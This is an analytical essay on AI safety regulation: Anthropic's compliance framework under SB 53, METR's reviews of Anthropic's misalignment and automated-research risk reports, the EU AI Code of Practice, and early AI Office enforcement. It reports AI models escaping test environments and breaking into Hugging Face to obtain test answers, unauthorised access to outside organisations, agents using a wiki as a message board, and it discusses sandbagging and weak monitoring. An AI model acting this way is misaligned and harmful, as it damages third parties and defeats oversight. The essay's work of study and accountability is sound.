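
Anthropic announced the Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 came into force. Anthropic had endorsed the law, praising it for requiring transparency while leaving developers flexibility over their safety measures. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. It sorts models' capabilities in these areas into tiers and describes how Anthropic reduces the risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

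The legal document is therefore broader than the voluntary one in some respects. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and will use other documents where the law requires more.

Some commitments have also moved from the voluntary policy to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which has legal force. Under version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic planned audits of its security programme, including independent testing by expert red-teamers. These audit commitments are now in the Frontier Compliance Framework instead. Security commitments are harder to ignore there, so a deletion from the voluntary policy is not always a retreat.

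The compliance document reached version 2 on 24 July 2026. A changelog summarises the revisions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions from public view. By contrast, it keeps earlier versions of its voluntary policy online and supplies marked-up copies for the recent changes. Old wording matters more for the compliance document, because that document has legal force. If an incident had taken place in March 2026, an outsider judging whether Anthropic had followed its framework would need the text in force that month, but would have only the company's summary of what it later changed.

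### Which promises the law can reach

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and Anthropic has designated its Frontier Compliance Framework as that document. In a footnote to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" there in the ordinary sense, to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and that it addresses SB 53's definition "in separate compliance frameworks". To enforce a promise in the voluntary policy, California would probably first have to show that the promise was part of the legal framework despite this footnote. The conditional promises to delay a model, the outside reviews of Risk Reports and the public safety goals are all in the voluntary policy.

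So most of Anthropic's ambitious commitments are in the document that the law is less likely to cover. But Anthropic's page on how it meets its voluntary commitments presents both documents under a single heading, and a reader could easily take them for one set of equally binding promises.

There is still a good case for keeping the two documents separate. A sensible lawyer would not let a company make a binding promise to solve a research problem it was only moderately confident it could solve. If the Roadmap's goals carried penalties, Anthropic would probably replace them with goals it had already met. A voluntary document also lets the company discuss dangers that no statute defines and recommend rules stricter than those it follows. Without such a document, the company might never publish some of its ambitions, and legislators can later copy those that prove workable.

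This argument is convincing for research goals and recommendations to the industry, but much less so for a promise to delay a dangerous model, which the company has the power to keep. Leaving that promise outside the legal framework protects Anthropic's freedom to change its mind, and has little to do with how hard the promise is to keep. SB 53 largely lets developers decide which promises go in the legal framework, so a company can leave out the most burdensome ones.

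Anthropic has some checks of its own on the voluntary policy. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were safe, which is left to the reviewers of the Risk Reports.

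### What METR found

Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Otherwise, a review takes place only if the company chooses to have one or the trust requests it. Anthropic has nevertheless used outside reviewers from the start. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the first report's section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match.

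In October, METR examined the August report's section on misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it was wrong.

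METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Anthropic's own recommendations allow a developer to rely heavily on a model's limited capabilities at first, but call for more evidence as the risk grows. That argument stops holding as models improve. METR found the rest of the case much weaker and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This is more serious than disagreeing with the rating, because the same methods might also lead to a "low" rating for a dangerous model.

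The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have been too confident in the safeguards. An outsider with access to the full text could correct that impression, which is a strong argument for a verification duty.

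Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, without testing the models or inspecting Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's own policy sets stronger terms for a full external review, allowing reviewers to publish anything that is not confidential. However, the policy does not require the company to act on a critical review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

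Anthropic had already begun to offer better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

The first results came on 5 November, after METR had seen extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even uncertainty about whether the threshold has been crossed is a problem for a framework that relies on thresholds, because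 the warning is useful only if it comes early.

METR had greater access to evidence but could not publish all of it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

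## The EU Code of Practice: the framework as a way to comply with the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable AI models in the EU, whether or not they write a safety framework. It states these duties in four short clauses. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Adopting a framework is the first of the ten commitments in the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

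### The legal chain

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. This risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products that use the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

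Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider, the company that places the model on the EU market, must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention a framework, thresholds or a rule for halting a release, and a company could read "adequate" in many ways.

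Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply the detail. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting, and a code should cover at least the duties in Article 55 and the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August. The drafters missed the first deadline by ten weeks but met the second. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance.

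### What a signature is worth

Demonstrating compliance by following the Code is weaker than having a presumption of conformity, which a company gets by following a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request). Under that presumption, regulators start by assuming that the company complies with the duties the standard covers. A company that follows the Code has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but the AI Office can still find that it has breached Article 55. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 also lets companies rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

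EU legislators confirmed this reading in July 2026, when they amended the Act. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. The earlier Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute has kept online, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which could have made the Code matter more. The amendment removed that power. The new wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the Commission to assess whether a code is adequate, publish its assessment and monitor the results.

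Signing mainly brings easier supervision. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin expected this to mean potentially fewer audits and easier information requests. Signatories also had a year to adjust. The Commission said it would treat those that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, and would enforce full compliance with fines only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, and would have to sign again if the Code were updated.

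A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. It must report its measures to the AI Office and show that they are an adequate alternative. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Companies that reject the Code will therefore probably still have to explain where their practices differ from it. The Commission also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

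### How the experts drafted it

The Commission launched the drafting process in July 2024. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and the member states. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the text. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter.

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 responses to the opening consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second. The third draft was open for comment until 30 March 2025 and contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The experts reduced these to ten in the final version. They also decided against key performance indicators, which Article 56 mentions as an option, and instead made the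 reporting commitments more precise.

The drafters named industry best practice among their sources, along with international approaches, which could include the Seoul commitments. They did not trace individual clauses to particular companies, but some clearly resemble existing company policies. The Code requires companies to test their models at "trigger points", which they may define by time or training compute, among other things, much as Anthropic's voluntary policy already did. The Code goes further by requiring a company to justify its choice of trigger points in a document that the regulator reads.

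The Code also includes capability thresholds, which it calls "systemic risk tiers", and adds a requirement to forecast when models will cross them. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and must explain its assumptions. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts give both the AI Office and the company's own security team time to prepare.

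### The framework and its updates

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The framework describes the company's current and planned measures for managing systemic risk. It sets out the trigger points, the risk tiers, the safeguards needed at each tier, and the forecasts. It also states who in the company is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed.

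A company must notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must then approve its framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. This approval is internal, and the Code does not require the AI Office's consent.

The company must then implement the framework. It runs lighter tests throughout the model's life and a full assessment, at minimum, before release. In the full assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

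The rules on updates are more exact than those in most voluntary frameworks. A company must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the release of the model. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence, or will do so. Examples include a serious incident, a near miss, or a safeguard that has become much less effective. The assessment has two parts:

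- **Adequacy:** whether the framework suits the company's models as they are now and as it expects them to be over the next 12 months.
- **Adherence:** every instance since the last assessment in which the company did not follow its framework, and the reasons. If there is a risk of further lapses, the company must plan how to prevent them.

Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework and each update within five business days of approving it.

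A company can still weaken its framework under these rules, but it must tell the regulator within about a week and give a reason. The adherence review could be more revealing, because it requires a company to write down its own breaches, as Anthropic did voluntarily in October 2024. However, the Code does not expressly require the company to send this review to the AI Office, which may have to ask for it.

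### Identifying and analysing risks

Every signatory with a model in scope must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion, so it would not satisfy the Code on its own.

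A company must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decides which of them its model poses. For each risk it identifies, whether or not the Code specifies it, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

To analyse a risk, the company gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and uses it to design and run evaluations of the model. It then works out how the model could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. A qualitative estimate such as "moderate" is enough, and no numerical probability is required.

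The Code requires testers to work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people trying to misuse it would. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. For most risks, the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing an evaluation.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. A company can go without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. This exemption applies only if the company finds no materially different risk scenario, no benchmark scores above the earlier model's (apart from minor increases that do not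 materially raise the risk), and no known difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The earlier model may have been on the market before the Code appeared, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exemption applies. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections cover researchers who test models, but probably not those who only review a company's reports, as METR did for Anthropic in October 2026.

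### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In both cases, it must explain how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable and add a safety margin for whatever its tests may have missed. The Code leaves the size of this margin to the company.

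The next rule is an if-then commitment. A company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, such as restricting, withholding or recalling the model, then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are reckless, so on this point it is stricter than Anthropic's current voluntary policy. A company might try to include competitors' behaviour in its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to justify that definition to the AI Office.

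The Code's main weakness is that each company still sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The Code does not specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or what probability of a catastrophe is tolerable. Two signatories could both follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. But under the Code, unlike under a purely voluntary framework, a regulator with legal powers reviews the company's justification and can find it unconvincing.

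### Safeguards and security

Safety measures must be "appropriate", which includes withstanding attempts to get around them. The Code's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing the model first to vetted users. Companies may choose other measures.

The security commitment requires a company to set a goal that names the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include an outside group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This description fits a capable criminal organisation better than a large state's intelligence service, but the company must also consider any other attackers it expects.

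The security goal must also cover threats from insiders. The Code's examples include senior managers, senior researchers and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. Here the Code requires more than Anthropic's voluntary policy did after its May 2025 revision.

An appendix lists specific security measures, including keeping a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypting the weights, checking at least every six months who has access, and running background checks on staff who could reach them. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The whole security commitment stops applying once the company publishes the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

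### The model report

The framework describes a company's general approach, and the model report applies it to one model. The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. Stating those conditions is useful because it commits the company in advance to reconsidering if they occur.

The report also gives the AI Office material to check the company's reasoning. It contains all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. In the report, the company compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from a model whose abilities testers have fully brought out. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other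 AI systems in that work.

The company must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay. The AI Office may therefore receive the evidence on the day of release, too late to examine it first. The Code creates no licensing system, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

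A company must revise the report if something materially undermines its case for release. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable replacement is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Oversight belongs to the board or a similar body. Ownership, the day-to-day management of the risks, falls to executives who run activities such as research or product development. Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them. Assurance means telling the board whether the arrangement works, for example through internal audit.

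In the one structure that the Code describes and presumes to be sufficient, the executive in charge of monitoring cannot also run research or product development, since someone under pressure to release a model is badly placed to judge its dangers. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements. All signatories must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that the company does not retaliate against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

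On 28 October 2026, nearly three months after fines became possible, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret this commitment. The study concentrates on the four responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. The checklist makes it easier for a company to comply and for a regulator to point out what is missing, but it cannot establish whether the executive in charge of monitoring would be able to stop a profitable release.

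### Incidents and records

When a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, or finds this reasonably likely, it has two to fifteen days to send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
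| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then a final report within 60 days of doing so. The final report analyses the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Samwald and colleagues add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

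Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and to provide them to the AI Office on request. Signatories must also be able to document their key decisions about risk.

### What the public may see

The public receives much less than the regulator. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary of its report on a model that is similarly safe or safer, and if all its models meet that standard, it need not publish a summary of its framework either.

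The publication duty is therefore the weakest of the four in the Code, while the duties on content and verification are fairly strong. Outsiders may see only a summary of an updated framework, while the AI Office receives the full changelog. The Act also requires the authorities to keep confidential any information they receive under Article 55, including trade secrets. This encourages companies to be candid with the regulator, but the public has to trust the regulator to notice problems and act on them.

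### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Counting xAI, nine of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments appeared on the page. The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not appear, nor did Alibaba or DeepSeek.

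The Safety and Security chapter applies to fewer companies than the total number of signatories suggests. Many signatories are small or specialised developers, and a company whose models pose no systemic risk can commit to only the documentation and copyright duties. The experts wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic risk duties.

xAI signed only this chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

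Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had already published a framework after Seoul, so it was not rejecting frameworks altogether. Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that Meta places on the EU market.

### Objections and replies

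The European Commission answers the charge of overreach by saying that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet those they already have. This is legally correct, because a company can decline to sign and comply in another way. But the objection has some force in practice, because a company that leaves out forecasts, risk tiers or a separation between monitoring and product development may have to explain why in its gap analysis, even though Article 55 does not require them. However, the Act's duties are so general that any useful guidance would have to add such detail.

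During the drafting, industry representatives also argued that companies should update their reports when a model's risk changed substantially, and that the access proposed for outside evaluators went far beyond existing practice. The final text keeps the six-monthly updates and the outside evaluations, but partly meets these objections through the exemptions for unchanged models, similarly safe models and companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

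Civil society groups objected that the third draft treated discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights as optional. The final version requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, and gives discrimination and privacy as examples. But only the four named risks are compulsory for every model in scope, so a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. The Partnership on AI, which contributed to the drafting, welcomed the Code as clear guidance that would support responsible innovation.

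Some of the most detailed criticism came from the drafters. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine chairs and vice-chairs called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They shared the worry that the rules could come to cover too many models. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered a handful of models when the Act passed, and they cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, look for measures other than computing power, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

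They also wanted reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years. Any new text will still need the companies' signatures, so a company can decline a stricter version and demonstrate compliance by other means.

The drafters' greatest concern was whether the AI Office could use the information it would receive. They recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, a unit to follow developments at the frontier, and higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts. They supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Under the July 2026 amendment, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but the EU's normal budget procedure determines the amount.

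## The AI Office begins to enforce

During the first year of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to compel them, which it exercises through the AI Office. The new powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The July amendment to the Act postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but left these powers unchanged (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

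### The four powers

Article 91 lets the AI Office demand technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, treats this power as the foundation for the others, because the office cannot judge a company's compliance without reliable information. The AI Office already receives signatories' frameworks, so it could use Article 91 to demand the material behind them, such as records of decisions or a company's review of its own lapses.

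If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts who advise on enforcement. The company must give the evaluators access to the model, including its source code if they request it. The evaluators could assess the model against the company's framework. For example, if the company has placed its model below a certain risk tier for cyberattacks, they could run their own tests to check this.

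Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission can then make legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. A promise in a company's framework to withhold a dangerous model is normally only part of its case that it complies with the Act. If the company offered that promise as a commitment in the dialogue and the Commission accepted it, the promise would itself be legally binding.

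Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It cannot fine a company simply for breaking a promise in its framework, because it would have to show a breach of the Act. The broken promise would still be useful evidence, and it would be hard for the company to argue that a standard it wrote itself was unreasonable.

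The AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, as the Code's drafters had recommended. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a second channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Tips from either group could help the AI Office decide which documents to demand.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

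On 21 July, twelve days before the powers took effect, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the week before, when it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model powered it. The system had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

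OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the models broke in to get the answers. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, and the other was more capable and unreleased. OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident".

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

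The Commission gave a different account. On 31 July, an official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it of incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two accounts are compatible if Benifei meant Parliament and the public, who do not see what companies report to the AI Office in confidence. If so, his complaint is about a real weakness. European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, observed that almost everything known about the break-in came from the company responsible for it.

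### Which incidents companies must report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but legal experts disagree about whether it had to. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

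The answer may depend on which model was involved. The SME Alliance argues that OpenAI had duties to secure GPT-5.6 Sol and report serious incidents because the model was released and available in Europe. That argument would not have applied if the unreleased model had acted alone, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same. OpenAI's critics could still point out that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development. The Code also covers risks before release, but it cannot remove an exemption in the law.

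A company must also decide whether an incident is serious. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers every kind of harm for which the Code sets a reporting deadline except cybersecurity breaches, so a break-in at a software company does not clearly fit it. The Code gives companies five days to report such breaches, but the five days start only once a company has reason to think its own model was involved. Hugging Face noticed the attack against it but did not know whose model was behind it.

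On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed a second case, in which OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

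Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI filed an incident report. Euractiv reports that the company did not file one, and suggests that it may be interpreting "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would report only the largest incidents to the AI Office, which would depend on outsiders to discover the rest. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

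### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed them that week in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Their focus on safety and security was no surprise, since Borak (2026) had reported in July, in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, that the AI Office would probably begin with issues like these that are common to all providers.

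The AI Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent humans or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The Code covers most of these safety subjects, so a signatory with a thorough framework and model report should already have much of the answer. A company with a vague framework would have to supply the missing detail, and the regulator could fine it for misleading answers.

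If a company ignores one of these requests, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one too, according to Euractiv.

Virkkunen said the first round did not include every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Cornelißen adds that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. On 11 September, Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and publicly raised the possibility of recalling a model in an extreme case. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which gave the EU a source of technical evidence besides the companies' own documents.

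By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article.

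Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

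Press coverage up to early December 2026 records no formal proceedings against a model provider, no order under Article 93 and no fine. The companies' replies have not become public.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in late July. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who gave slightly different figures: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. The Code's drafters had supported a safety unit of 100. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget, which would bring the safety team to at most 76 people.

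If the Code's safety chapter applies to 15 companies, the upper end of the drafters' estimate, the current safety team has about two and a half people per company to read frameworks, model reports and incident reports and to test models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for active enforcement, therefore told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

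An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. The newsletter reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has also criticised the pace of enforcement and considers the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-moving technology.

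Christoph makes the best case that a small regulator can still make a difference. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months and then against several other large companies. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. But platforms that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission began to request information and pursue specific failures. An information request also takes far less work to write than to answer. Christoph acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the team enforcing that law was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

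AI companies show signs of a similar effect, though the cause is uncertain. OpenAI had its Frontier Governance Framework ready before the powers took effect. On 16 September it announced an internal procedure for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models more quickly. By then it also faced critical press coverage and public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies, so these steps cannot be attributed to the AI Office alone.

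Even a small team can learn a lot from documents. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's August risk report came from reading alone, and the AI Office did not need a laboratory to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic had told it too little. But careful reading cannot reveal an incident that a company has left out, as in the RubyGems case, which outside researchers had to uncover. The power to demand documents probably changes what companies write down and disclose. Checking whether what they write is true and complete will take more evaluators and more use of Article 92.

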